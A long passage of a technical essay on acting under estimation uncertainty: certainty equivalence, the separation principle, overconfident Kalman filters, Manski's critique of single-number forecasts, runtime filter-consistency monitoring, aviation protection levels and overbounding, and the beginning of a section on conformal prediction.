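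The paint factory is good evidence for the position. The team needed three hours with a desk calculator to set up the rule and five minutes for each monthly decision. It compared the rule with six years of the factory's actual performance and estimated that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. The rule also worked with rough inputs. According to Klein, overestimating the costs by 100% or underestimating them by 50% would have made the result only 11% more expensive.

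Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the method as two separate steps. The decision maker first solves the problem as if the future were known, then substitutes the best forecasts for the unknown values. Greater uncertainty makes the decision maker worse off but leaves the decision rule unchanged.

### The separation principle

The drone doesn't know its exact present position either. The *separation principle* lets engineers design the estimator and the controller independently, then feed the estimate to the controller as if it were the truth. The standard setting is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which combines linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise.

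Let $x_k$ be the drone's offset from the marker in metres at step $k$, and $u_k$ the commanded move. Gusts add a random displacement $w_k$ with variance 2 m², so

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k.$$

Suppose each step costs $x_k^2 + 2u_k^2$, which penalizes both being off the marker and moving a lot. In steady flight the average of $2x_k^2$ is the same at every step, so adding $2x_{k+1}^2 - 2x_k^2$ to the cost doesn't change its average. After this addition, the expected cost per step simplifies to

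$$4 + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_k + x_k/2)^2\big].$$

If the drone's offset were known, the best command would be $u_k = -x_k/2$, a move halfway back to the marker. With only an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ with error variance $P$, the best command is $-\hat{x}_k/2$, by the same squared-error argument. The average cost is then $4+P$, where the 4 comes from the gusts and $P$ from uncertainty about the offset. The factor of one half doesn't depend on the strength of the gusts or the quality of the sensor.

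This works only because the commands don't affect $P$. The filter includes each command in its next prediction, so a large move leaves the estimate of the drone's state no more uncertain than a small one. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) report in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that early authors often assumed this independence without proving it. The independence holds in step-by-step problems like this one but is hard to prove in continuous time.

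In other problems it is false. If the drone's camera gets a clearer view of the marker from lower down, descending reduces $P$, and the best action may be to descend for that view. Control theorists call this the *dual effect*, because an action then changes both the state and how accurately the controller can estimate it. A controller that treats its estimate as the truth will not choose an action in order to improve that estimate.

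The separation principle is a reason to leave the covariance out of the message to the controller, but the filter still needs a correct covariance to compute its gain. With a sensor variance of 4 m², the honest filter from the first section has an error variance of 2 m² after each measurement, which gives an average cost of 6. The overconfident filter, with its process noise set too low, has an actual error variance of 15.6 m², which raises the same controller's average cost to 19.6. With the honest filter, the cost is still 6 if the controller receives only the estimate, or even an estimate with an interval that is far too narrow.

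### Which conditions fail in safety work

The drone example assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise, no limits that the drone must stay within, and a correct model. The Gaussian assumption matters least. *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019) proves that the separation principle follows from the linear equations and the quadratic cost, whatever the distribution of the initial state. Georgiou and Lindquist extend the principle to noise with sudden jumps. In these non-Gaussian cases, the controller must use the state's true mean given the measurements, which can differ from a Kalman filter's estimate.

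Using the mean of an unknown quantity gives the mean outcome if the outcome is linear in that quantity, but generally not otherwise. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, point out that "replace the unknown by its mean" is ambiguous, because the mean of a square is not the square of the mean. Suppose a car is equally likely to be travelling at 10 or 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². It will need 10 m or 40 m to stop, which averages 25 m, but at its mean speed of 15 m/s it would need only 22.5 m. Someone given only the mean speed can't work out the mean stopping distance without knowing the spread of speeds.

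*Revisiting Certainty Equivalence* (2026) argues that the separation of estimation and control generally fails in nonlinear systems, even without noise or modelling errors. The loss in performance may be small, though. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) considers controllers that treat an estimate as the truth in general nonlinear problems, and derives upper limits on how far they fall short of optimal when the costs and dynamics are smooth. This is probably the best modern argument for acting on a single estimate, since many systems are nearly linear in normal operation.

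The cost of a collision, however, jumps at the moment of contact instead of changing smoothly. Acting on the mean also works badly when one kind of error has a far higher cost than the other, as in the propellant example. The mean can even be a value that never occurs. *Certainty equivalence*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example where, with one choice of numbers, a quantity is −1 in 99% of cases and 99 in the remaining 1%. Its mean is 0, and acting on that mean leads to almost three times the cost of the best action.

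The overconfident filter fails most clearly at hard limits. Suppose the drone hovers beside a wall, and its operator accepts a 0.1% chance that the drone is past the wall when its estimated position is clear. For Gaussian errors, the estimated position must stay 3.09 standard deviations from the wall, which is 4.4 m with the honest filter. The overconfident filter reports a standard deviation of 0.49 m, so the controller leaves only 1.5 m, and the filter's real errors in the direction of the wall exceed that distance 35% of the time.

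Recent work on control with safety limits therefore makes the controller use the interval's width again. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) notes that the true state can be outside its limits even when the estimated state is within them, and tightens the limits to allow for the estimation error. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) likewise replaces the safety condition on the true state with a stricter one on the estimate. The controller can still act on a point estimate inside the tightened limits, but the width is needed to set them. An interval that is too wide also causes problems here. In the setting of *On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering* (2026), which has limits of this kind, a larger covariance always brings the controller closer to having no permissible action.

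### When the model is wrong

The last condition is a correct model, which no engineer has. John Doyle showed in 1978 how much this can matter. A *stability margin* is how far a real system can differ from its model before the control loop becomes unstable and each correction makes the error larger. Controllers designed for a quadratic cost have large margins if they can measure the full state. The loop stays stable even if the actuators have half, or many times, their expected effect. Engineers had wondered whether a similar guarantee holds when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

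Doyle found that linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers have no guaranteed stability margins. In his example, which has only two state variables, actuators 6.25% stronger than the model assumes make the loop unstable for any choice of noise and cost, and for some choices an arbitrarily small error is enough. The estimator, the regulator and their combination are optimal only for the system in the model, so designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller.

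Reporting the covariance would not have helped, because the filter computes it from the same model. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model, which makes the filter more cautious than the designer's best guess about the real noise would make it. The designer must choose carefully where this noise enters, since increasing the noise already in Doyle's example makes the margins worse.

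Hansen and Sargent consider a decision maker who distrusts the model and wants a rule that works reasonably well for a range of similar models. The two steps of certainty equivalence still apply, but in the second step the decision maker forecasts with a deliberately pessimistic model. The size of the random disturbances then affects the decision rule, even though the loss is still quadratic.

### Why organisations ask for one number

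Organisations have reasons to want a single number even when the mathematics doesn't favour one. It lets the many people who act on a forecast plan for the same outcome. If a paint factory's buyer plans for the top of a sales range and its personnel manager for the bottom, the factory will have more ingredients than its staff can mix. A single number also makes it easier to tell who was wrong. A forecaster who gives a wide enough range is never wrong, and an official who receives it can defend almost any decision by pointing to one end. A range that includes both a collision and a comfortable miss also gives a satellite operator little help in deciding what to do.

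The economist Charles Manski has long argued against this practice. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), he uses *incredible certitude* to mean exact predictions and estimates that rest on assumptions too weak to support them. One of his main examples is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed laws would affect the US federal budget. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years, and it warned in words that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski calls such a figure a "conventional certitude", because people generally accept it as true although it may not be. He also describes "dueling certitudes", which are contradictory predictions, each stated as if it were certain, from studies that make different assumptions.

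Manski reports several reasons why people give single estimates. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told him at a 1988 conference, "The client needs a point." A former director of the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty in its official predictions. Oskar Morgenstern wrote in 1963 that statistical agencies feared losing funding if they raised too many doubts about their figures. Researchers also gain more recognition for strong findings than for cautious ones. These incentives explain why people overstate their certainty, but they don't show that the recipients of the estimates benefit, so Manski examines three arguments that they do.

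One argument for acting on a single estimate is that people can't cope with uncertainty. In a story economists tell, President Lyndon Johnson rejected a forecast given as a range, saying "Ranges are for cattle." Manski replies that clinical intolerance of uncertainty is rare. Psychologists associate it with generalized anxiety disorder, which surveys find in 3 to 7% of people at some point in their lives. This is weak evidence about officials, who may ignore or misread a range without having the disorder. Experiments that give people intervals and observe their decisions are a better test.

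The second argument is that treating one possibility as the truth saves effort. Manski gives a condition under which this is safe. Suppose outcomes range in value from 0 to 1, and the assumed possibility has probability $\alpha$. If it is true, the best action is worth $w_1$ and the next best $w_2$. In the worst case, the best action is worth nothing under every other possibility while some alternative is worth 1. Even then, no alternative has a higher expected value if

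$$\alpha w_1 \ge \alpha w_2 + (1-\alpha).$$

With values of 0.9 and 0.6, the shortcut is safe if the assumption is at least 77% likely to be true. The shortcut requires more certainty when a mistake would be worse. If 0 is a fatal collision, for example, most ordinary outcomes are close to 1, and with values of 0.99 and 0.98, the assumption must be at least 99% likely.

Manski largely accepts the third argument, coordination, for accounting and similar rules. The US government, for example, needs one population figure for each state to divide seats in the House of Representatives. But people can agree to use a number without claiming it is exact. He recommends that the Congressional Budget Office keep its single figure for the federal accounts and add a range, such as the 10th to 90th percentile of possible outcomes. This seems right, since everyone can plan on the same figure and still see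 how far wrong it might be.

An organisation can also prevent a range from being used to justify any choice at all by agreeing in advance how to decide from it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski argues that planners can make reasonable choices without first settling on one of several theories that fit the evidence. One of the rules he discusses, *minimax regret*, selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best possible result. Suppose an existing treatment cures 60% of patients and a new one cures between 40% and 90%. Giving everyone the new treatment could leave the cure rate 20 percentage points below the best possible, and giving it to nobody could leave it 30 points below. If 60% of patients receive it, the shortfall is at most 12 points. An official who saw only the midpoint of 65% would give everyone the new treatment.

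The objection still has some force, because a different rule can give a different answer. An official who wanted the best worst-case cure rate would keep everyone on the existing treatment. Someone therefore has to choose the rule and take responsibility for it, even when a forecaster reports only one number, which makes the choice harder to see.

Engineers can decide whether a single estimate is enough for a particular system by asking whether errors in opposite directions are equally harmful and whether there is a limit that the true state must not cross. They can also recompute the best action with the reported width doubled. For the drone above an open field, the command is still to move halfway back to the marker. For the drone beside the wall, doubling the width increases the minimum permitted distance from 4.4 m to 8.7 m, so the controller needs the width as an input.

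## The case for reporting when Gaussian assumptions fail

The controller of the drone beside the wall needs an interval width, but a standard Kalman filter calculates it without using the measured values. The variance that sets this width depends only on the process noise $Q$ and the measurement noise $R$, which the designer chooses. Two drones with the same settings therefore report the same variance, even if one has innovations of 20 cm and the other 20 m.

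A covariance is correct only if the model behind it is. According to *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026), when a system is linear and Gaussian and the filter's model matches it, the errors average zero, their covariance equals the reported one, and innovations at different times are uncorrelated. If the model is wrong, the errors become biased and successive innovations become correlated. The argument for reporting failures is that a recipient can use the covariance safely only while these conditions hold, so the system should monitor them and send a warning when they don't.

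### Heavy tails

An error distribution has heavy tails if large errors occur much more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, describe this in satellite navigation, where small errors often fit a Gaussian but errors beyond two or three standard deviations are too frequent for one. One cause is multipath, in which a signal reaches the receiver after bouncing off a building.

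Suppose 95% of a receiver's errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, and the other 5%, which occur during reflections, have a standard deviation of 3 m. The overall variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4 m², so an engineer who fits a Gaussian reports a standard deviation of 1.18 m.

| Interval | Misses the Gaussian predicts | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard deviations (±2.3 m) | 5% | 4.1% |
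| 3 standard deviations (±3.5 m) | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 5.33 standard deviations (±6.3 m) | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 in 1,000 |

The usual tests would not reveal the problem, as with the tracker that reported the same error in dry weather and rain. The average NEES is exactly 1, and the 95% interval is slightly too wide. But errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations are about 18,000 times as frequent as the Gaussian predicts.

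To miss only once in ten million times, the interval would have to extend 14.3 m on either side of the estimate at all times. Navigation engineers often widen the Gaussian to cover the tails, which they call overbounding, but Li and colleagues note that this makes it needlessly wide for ordinary errors. A receiver that could recognize reflections could report ±5.3 m in normal conditions and ±16 m during reflections, an average of ±5.9 m.

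### Several possible positions

Terrain-referenced navigation locates an aircraft by comparing the height of the ground beneath it with a map. Suppose a river runs along a valley, and the ground is 300 m high both 2 km east and 2 km west of it. A measured height of 300 m fits both. If the aircraft is equally likely to be at either place, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance peaks over the river, where the aircraft can't be.

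A conventional filter usually makes a different mistake. It treats the terrain as a straight line with the slope of the ground beneath its predicted position. If that position is on the eastern side and the ground rises 1 m in every 10 m, a height error of 1 m corresponds to a position error of 10 m. The filter therefore reports a position 2 km east of the river, accurate to 10 m, but half the time the aircraft is 4 km away.

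Jiang, Tao and Moura (2026) simulated this kind of navigation with four common nonlinear versions of the Kalman filter in *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering*. They divided the NEES by the number of position coordinates, so an honest filter would average 1. With a height error of 1 m, the conventional filters averaged between 1,300 and 4,100. The proposed remedy averages the slope at several points across the uncertain region. After each update, the filter repeats the calculation around its new position and withdraws the update if the uncertainty has grown. This reduced the averages to between about 5.5 and 120. With height errors of 13.3 m or more, they were between 0.97 and 1.20.

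As in the 2024 paper by Jiang, Shi and Moura, the filters were most overconfident with the most precise sensor. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some overconfidence remained because a mean and a covariance can't describe a distribution with several peaks. No single width is adequate for such a distribution, so the report has to list the possible positions.

Typical accuracy was a poor guide to how large the errors could get. Across 300 simulated setups, the median error was about 28 m for the simplest conventional filter and 26 m for the improved version, but the 95th-percentile errors were 176 m and 70 m.

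### Correlated errors counted as independent

Averaging many measurements removes only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a laser scanner takes 100 readings of a distance. Each has an independent error of 10 cm, and all of them share a calibration error of 5 cm (both are standard deviations). The error of the average is

$$\sqrt{10^2/100 + 5^2} = 5.1\ \text{cm}.$$

A filter that treats all the errors as independent reports

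$$\sqrt{(10^2+5^2)/100} = 1.1\ \text{cm}.$$

With 10,000 readings, the real error is still 5.0 cm but the reported one falls to 0.1 cm.

Rønning and colleagues traced the overconfidence of several laser-based filters to this mistake. One filter matched about 5,700 points per scan to its map and counted each as an independent measurement, which implies an accuracy of 0.7 mm in each direction. Its actual error was about 6 cm. Calibration errors, timing offsets and drift in the map had moved all the points of a scan together. The filter would have had to count each scan as only one or two independent points for its covariance to reflect its actual error.

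The obvious repair is to add a shared displacement to the filter's model of each scan. When Rønning and colleagues tried this, the covariance became honest only if they assumed a 1.1 m displacement, although the innovations indicated about 4 mm. They concluded that the shared error builds up in the map, where the innovations can't reveal it.

The same mistake can make an evaluation of a filter overconfident. Suppose an engineer averages a score over 1,000 scans, and the score has a standard deviation of 1 cm. The 95% interval for the average would be ±0.06 cm if the scans were independent, but it is ±0.83 cm if successive scans have a correlation of 0.99.

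### Unmodelled changes

A filter's model can also be right for hours and then fail. The honest filter from the first section, with $Q$ at 2 m² and $R$ at 4 m², assumes the object has no steady motion. If the object starts to move away at 3 m per step, the estimate ends up lagging it by 3 m on average. The reported 95% interval is still ±2.8 m, but it now contains the true position only 44% of the time.

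Sensors can also become less accurate, as a camera does in fog. If the camera's errors double, this filter's actual error variance after each measurement rises from 2 to 6 m², while the reported variance stays at 2 m².

### Monitoring a filter while it runs

These changes do show up in the innovations. The most common monitor is the windowed NIS test, the sliding average described in the first section. With 35 one-dimensional measurements, an honest filter's average should lie between 0.59 and 1.52 95% of the time. When the camera's errors double, the expected value of each new term rises from 1 to about 3, so the average typically exceeds 1.52 after about ten measurements.

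The windowed NIS test squares each innovation, which discards its sign and makes the test slow to detect a small, steady bias. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) averages the innovations before squaring, so random errors cancel and a steady bias remains. If the tracked object moves away at 0.5 m per step, the average innovation shifts by 1 m. The test that averages first has an even chance of detecting this movement within about 30 measurements, while the windowed NIS test would need about 500.

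Neither test shows how much evidence supports a result. Griebel and colleagues' monitor uses *subjective logic*, an extension of probability theory that adds a separate number for lack of evidence.

1. It divides each innovation by its predicted standard deviation. If the filter's assumptions hold, the results follow a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. It sorts the results into bins. If there are four bins with equal Gaussian probability, each should receive about a quarter of the measurements.
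3. It calculates the uncertainty. With $W$ bins and $n$ measurements, this is $u = W/(W+n)$, so for four bins it is 0.5 after four measurements and 0.1 after 36.
4. It measures how far the shares in the bins are from the Gaussian ones and multiplies the result by $1-u$. This gives the *degree of conflict*, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose 15 of 36 measurements fall in each of the two outer bins and three in each of the two inner bins, as could happen with an overconfident filter. The degree of conflict is then 0.27. If the first four measurements all fall in the outer bins, two in each, the degree of conflict after those four is only 0.125, because four measurements are weak evidence.

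The monitor keeps a record of the last 35 measurements and a longer one. If the two differ by more than a set amount, it discards the longer record, so that a long period of normal operation can't hide a new fault.

The recipient can't tell from an overall score which assumption failed. Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic*, added separate scores for measurement noise, how often the sensor detects the object, and the number of false detections, known as clutter. They simulated three sensors following one vehicle and disturbed only the first. When they reduced its detection probability from 90% to 60%, as might happen if the setting sun blinded a camera, the detection score quickly exceeded its threshold, while the overall score hardly changed. When they halved the number of false detections, only the clutter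 score changed clearly.

The diagnosis was less clear when they made the first sensor's errors four times larger. The overall, detection and noise scores all rose, but the detection score rose first, although the fault was in the noise. The windowed NIS test responded faster than any of them, but it also flagged a healthy sensor, probably because the noisy sensor had already corrupted the shared track that the test compared both sensors against.

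### Comparing two estimators

Engineers can also look for overconfidence by running two estimators on the same object. Rønning and colleagues divide the squared difference between the estimates by the sum of their reported variances:

$$\frac{(\hat{x}_A-\hat{x}_B)^2}{P_A+P_B}.$$

If both variances are accurate and the errors are independent, this ratio follows a chi-square distribution, whose median in one dimension is 0.455. Suppose two estimators differ by 2 cm at every scan and report variances of 1 mm² and 4 mm². The ratio is 400/5 = 80, about 176 times the expected median, so at least one estimator must understate its variance by at least that factor. The test needs no ground truth, but it doesn't show which estimator is at fault.

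A small ratio does not prove that the reported uncertainties are accurate, because errors that the two estimators share, for example from using the same sensor, cancel in the difference. If each estimator had reported 5 cm², the ratio would have been 0.4 and the test would have found no problem, even if both were wrong by a metre in the same direction. For one pair of laser-based filters on easy routes, the test gave a factor of about 320, while comparison with a surveyed reference gave factors of about 5,600 and 14,000. Some of that gap could come from errors in the reference.

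A large ratio can also have other explanations. Radar engineers have long used the same calculation to decide whether two tracks belong to the same aircraft, and navigation engineers use a similar one to find faulty measurements. Both groups assume the reported variances are right. A disagreement shows something is wrong with the estimates or their variances, but a person or program has to find out what.

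### What the report should contain

A bare warning that an estimate is unreliable gives a planner little to act on. A more useful message would state which outputs are still valid, which condition failed, what the alternatives are and how many measurements the filter has recently rejected. For the aircraft over the valley, the message could look like this.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
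| Valid outputs | Altitude valid, horizontal position not valid |
| Failed condition | More than one position fits the measured height |
| Alternatives | 2 km east of the river (50%) or 2 km west (50%), each ±20 m |
| Rejected measurements | 0 of the last 35 |

With this message, a pilot could choose an altitude that clears the terrain around both positions.

Drone software already sends much of this information. PX4, an open-source autopilot, has separate flags for whether attitude, velocity and position are good enough for flight control. It also flags which kinds of measurement its filter has rejected and whether the filter has declared satellite navigation faulty and stopped using it. The status message described in HexDocs' *Common.Message.EstimatorStatus* includes the size of each innovation divided by the limit the filter allows. This ratio should normally be below 0.5. A value above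 1 means the filter has rejected the measurement, and the user should receive a warning. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the guide to another autopilot, gives values below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors.

Satellite collision warnings carry similar details. The Office of Space Commerce's *Recommendation on TraCSS CDM Fields*, written for the US government's civil warning service, lists the information analysts use to judge an orbit estimate, including the number of observations, when the last ones were made, and the share of residuals (differences between observed and calculated positions) that the calculation accepted. An analyst can therefore question a small covariance based on a few old observations.

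Unlike the aircraft example, none of these messages lists alternative estimates with their probabilities. Listing them would require a filter that keeps several hypotheses, which takes more computation, and a recipient that can plan for more than one of them.

### How gating hides a failure

The count of rejected measurements matters because a gate removes the evidence that a monitor needs. As the first section noted, the average NIS over accepted measurements is too low even for a perfect filter. For a two-dimensional measurement and a gate that accepts a share $p$ of valid readings, Or shows that the gate multiplies the average by

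$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}.$$

With a 95% gate, $\gamma$ is 0.842, so a perfect filter averages 1.685 instead of 2. Many trackers also choose the closest of several measurements inside the gate, which lowers the average further, to 0.91 with two candidates.

Next, Or simulated a tracker with a correct model, a 95% gate and an automatic tuner that adjusted the measurement noise to bring the average NIS to 2. The tuner settled at 80% of the true noise, and the average NEES was 4.96 instead of 4. When Or divided the NIS by $\gamma$ first, the tuner settled at 104% of the true noise and the NEES fell to 4.40. The filter was still overconfident, so correcting the NIS does not guarantee a covariance that matches the actual errors.

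A gate can also make a bad filter look good. Suppose a one-dimensional filter has a 95% gate and its innovations have four times the variance it predicts. The accepted measurements then have an average NIS of 1.12, close to the textbook value of 1. The fault shows in the rejection rate, which is 33% instead of 5%. Even if the real variance were a thousand times the prediction, the average over accepted measurements would stay below 1.28, and the 35-measurement test would seldom reach its limit of 1.52.

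A monitor should therefore calculate the NIS before the gate rejects any measurements, or at least count the rejections. A long series of rejections can mean that the sensor is faulty. It can also mean that the filter is faulty, as it did before the Japanese satellite Hitomi and the Moon lander HAKUTO-R were lost.

### Missed faults and false alarms

Slow faults are hard to detect even without a gate. Suppose the honest filter's sensor drifts by 10 cm per step. The estimate drifts with it, so the innovations average only 20 cm, while their predicted standard deviation is 2.8 m. After 100 steps the estimate is off by almost 10 m, but a test of the average innovation has only about an 11% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if nothing were wrong. In a simulation by Griebel and colleagues, a sensor's noise rose gradually from 1 m to 3 m, and both their monitor and the windowed NIS test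 took about 40 steps to distinguish that sensor from a healthy one.

Some faults even make measurements easier to predict. A robot that has stopped making progress sends nearly the same reading every time, so its innovations are small. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adds a separate rule that flags a robot as stalled after several readings with almost no progress, regardless of the NIS, but designers can write such rules only for failures they anticipate.

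Lower thresholds detect more faults but also produce more false alarms. A monitor that checks ten measurements a second with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 360 false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once in 100 hours, an operator would receive 36,000 false alarms for every real one and would soon ignore all alarms. Griebel and colleagues (2022) favour a sensitive setting because a missed fault is usually worse than an unnecessary check. That is sensible if a program does the checking, but less so if a person does. The robot monitor reduces flickering by clearing a flag only after several normal readings in a row.

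The thresholds usually rely on the Gaussian assumption too. To limit this monitor to one false alarm in 100 hours, a designer would set the threshold for $\nu^2/S$ at about 26. If the innovations had tails as heavy as those of the satellite receiver's errors, the same threshold would produce about 7,700 alarms in that time. The submarine cable paper recommends setting the threshold from recorded data when disturbances are not Gaussian or are correlated over time.

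How much a recipient can rely on a warning depends on how rare the recipient's errors have to be. Suppose the satellite receiver's monitor recognizes 99% of reflections. The missed 1% barely affects a planner that keeps margins of three standard deviations, raising the share of errors beyond its margin from 0.27% to 0.29%. But for a margin meant to fail once in ten million cases, the missed reflections raise the failure rate almost 400-fold. To keep that rate below twice its target, the monitor could miss only about one reflection in 38,000.

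## The case for a guaranteed bound instead of a distribution

Aviation engineers assume that monitors will miss some faults, so they give the aircraft an error bound wide enough to cover the errors that go undetected, and they rule out any landing approach for which that bound is too wide. Supporters of guaranteed bounds argue that other safety decisions should work the same way. They say that the recipient needs only a region and the probability that the truth lies outside it, and that a full distribution adds detail the estimator usually can't justify, especially in the tails.

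### Protection levels and alert limits

Satellite navigation alone isn't reliable enough to guide an aircraft down through cloud, so augmentation systems check it. Ground stations at known positions measure the satellites' errors, and geostationary satellites broadcast corrections and error estimates to aircraft. EGNOS does this in Europe, and WAAS does it in the United States. The FAA (2025), the US aviation regulator, counted 4,210 vertically guided approaches that use WAAS, at 2,033 airports.

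The aircraft's receiver turns the error estimates into a *protection level*. The FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions* defines the vertical protection level as half the length of a vertical segment, centred on the true position, that should contain the indicated position. *Integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the protection level without a timely warning. The *alert limit* is the largest protection level that regulators accept for a given operation. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable and the pilot may not use it for that approach.

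ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, sets the limits, and the European Union's *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) reproduces them. For the most demanding approaches that EGNOS supports, the integrity risk must be at most 2 in 10 million per approach, and a warning must reach the pilot within 6 seconds. The horizontal alert limit is 40 m. The vertical limit is 35 m for LPV-200, an approach in which the pilot can descend to 200 feet (61 m) before having to see the runway, and 50 m for APV-I, a less demanding type of approach.

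Suppose the designers allot a risk of one in ten million, half of the total permitted, to vertical errors. If those errors are Gaussian, the protection level is 5.33 standard deviations.

| | Quiet day | Disturbed day | Severe storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the vertical error | 4 m | 7 m | 10 m |
| Vertical protection level | 21 m | 37 m | 53 m |
| LPV-200 (limit 35 m) | available | unavailable | unavailable |
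| APV-I (limit 50 m) | available | available | unavailable |

On the disturbed day, the actual error is 95% of the time below 14 m, but the pilot still can't use LPV-200. The receiver only has to compare two numbers, because the regulators already took into account how much worse a crash is than a diversion when they chose the limits.

EGNOS's performance report for 2025 records no case in which the error of an LPV-200 position exceeded its protection level. The 27 monitoring stations covered about 5.7 million periods of 150 seconds, the length of an approach. Even if the risk had been exactly at the permitted limit, the chance of no failure in that many periods would have been about one in three, so the clean record is weaker evidence than it seems.

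The size of the errors is better evidence. At every station, the largest vertical error of the year was at most 40% of its protection level. If the protection levels had been 5.33 times the real standard deviation, errors would have exceeded that 40% mark about 3% of the time. The bounds were therefore much wider than that year's errors required, although they also have to cover satellite faults that did not occur that year.

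### Overbounding

The real distribution of satellite errors is irregular, and the broadcast has little room to describe it. Engineers therefore replace it with a simple distribution whose tails are at least as heavy, called an *overbound*. For errors that are symmetric around zero, a distribution $G$ overbounds the real distribution $F$ if

$$\Pr_G(|X|>x) \ge \Pr_F(|X|>x) \quad \text{for every } x \ge 0.$$

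A protection level calculated from $G$ is then never too small for $F$. A position error is a weighted sum of the errors from several satellites, so the bound must also hold when errors are added. As Li and colleagues recount, Bruce DeCleene proved in 2000 that it holds when the errors are independent and both distributions are symmetric with a single peak.

The usual overbound is a Gaussian, because it needs only one number per satellite and the variances add. But it becomes very wide when the real errors have heavy tails. In the previous section's example, a receiver's errors had a standard deviation of 1 m normally and 3 m during reflections, which occurred 5% of the time. Almost all sufficiently large errors come from reflections, so a Gaussian centred on zero can bound the errors at every threshold only if its standard deviation is at least 3 m. The receiver then has to treat every signal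 as if it were reflected.

This matters more when several satellites contribute. Suppose eight satellites have errors of this kind, each with a weight of 0.8 in the vertical position. The Gaussian overbound gives a variance of $8 \times 0.8^2 \times 9 = 46$ m² and a protection level of 36 m, which exceeds the 35 m limit and makes LPV-200 unavailable. If reflections affect each satellite independently, all eight signals are reflections only about once in 26 billion times, and the exact calculation gives a protection level of 20 m.

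### What the newer bounds gain

Three recent methods try to recover some of that difference without giving up the guarantee.

The *principal Gaussian overbound* fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the errors, a narrow one for ordinary errors and a wide one for the tail, then enlarges and shifts them until they form a bound. In *Jackknife ARAIM*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated aircraft approaches worldwide with non-Gaussian bounds of this type, using real data to model the errors. With GPS alone, the vertical protection level was below 45 m in 99.5% of cases, compared with 50 m for Gaussian bounds. Adding the European Galileo satellites worsened the Gaussian protection levels to above 60 m because of Galileo's heavy tails, while the non-Gaussian levels stayed below 40 m. With a 35 m alert limit, the non-Gaussian bounds allowed normal operation in over 92% of cases, a large gain but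 still short of the 99% availability that ICAO requires.

Li and colleagues instead use a Cauchy distribution for small errors, because its peak is sharper than a Gaussian's, and a Gaussian for large errors, because the Cauchy's tails are much heavier. For simulated symmetric errors, this reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% compared with a Gaussian overbound. For real, asymmetric errors, the reduction was 47% compared with a Gaussian method designed for such errors, and 21% compared with an existing non-Gaussian method.

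Combining mixtures can take a lot of computation. With twelve satellites and two Gaussians for each, a receiver has to track up to 4,096 combinations. *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the result to two Gaussians after adding each satellite. The method keeps the widest component and chooses the other so that the tail probability and its slope are unchanged at the protection level. The paper proves that the tail is nowhere lighter than before. Each reduction preserves the current protection level, though the final protection level can be wider than the exact result. In simulations with twelve error sources, the method took 8.7 milliseconds instead of 167. It also gave lower protection levels than a simpler way of merging down to two components in all 16 cases compared.

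A narrower bound depends more on its assumptions. If one building affects all eight signals in the example at the same moments, the protection level should be 32 m. A receiver that reported 20 m would then fail about once in 6,200 times instead of once in ten million. The 36 m Gaussian bound would still hold, because it already assumes that every signal is a reflection.

### Conformal prediction

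An overbound depends on an assumption about the tails. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, gives a bound without assuming any shape for the distribution. Its simplest form has three steps.

1. The engineer collects $n$ calibration cases in which the truth is known and records the size of the estimator's error in each.
2. The engineer sorts the errors and finds the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses.
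3. The estimator adds and subtracts that error from each new estimate.

With 99 trial runs of a car's tracker and $\alpha$ = 5%, the engineer uses the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4 m, an estimate of 52 m becomes an interval from 48 to 56 m. The guarantee requires only that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest error from the trial runs.

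The same idea works for categories. A classifier can report a *prediction set*, such as "pneumonia or COVID-19", instead of one diagnosis. In general, for an input $X$, a true value $Y$ and a set $C(X)$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[Y \in C(X)] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

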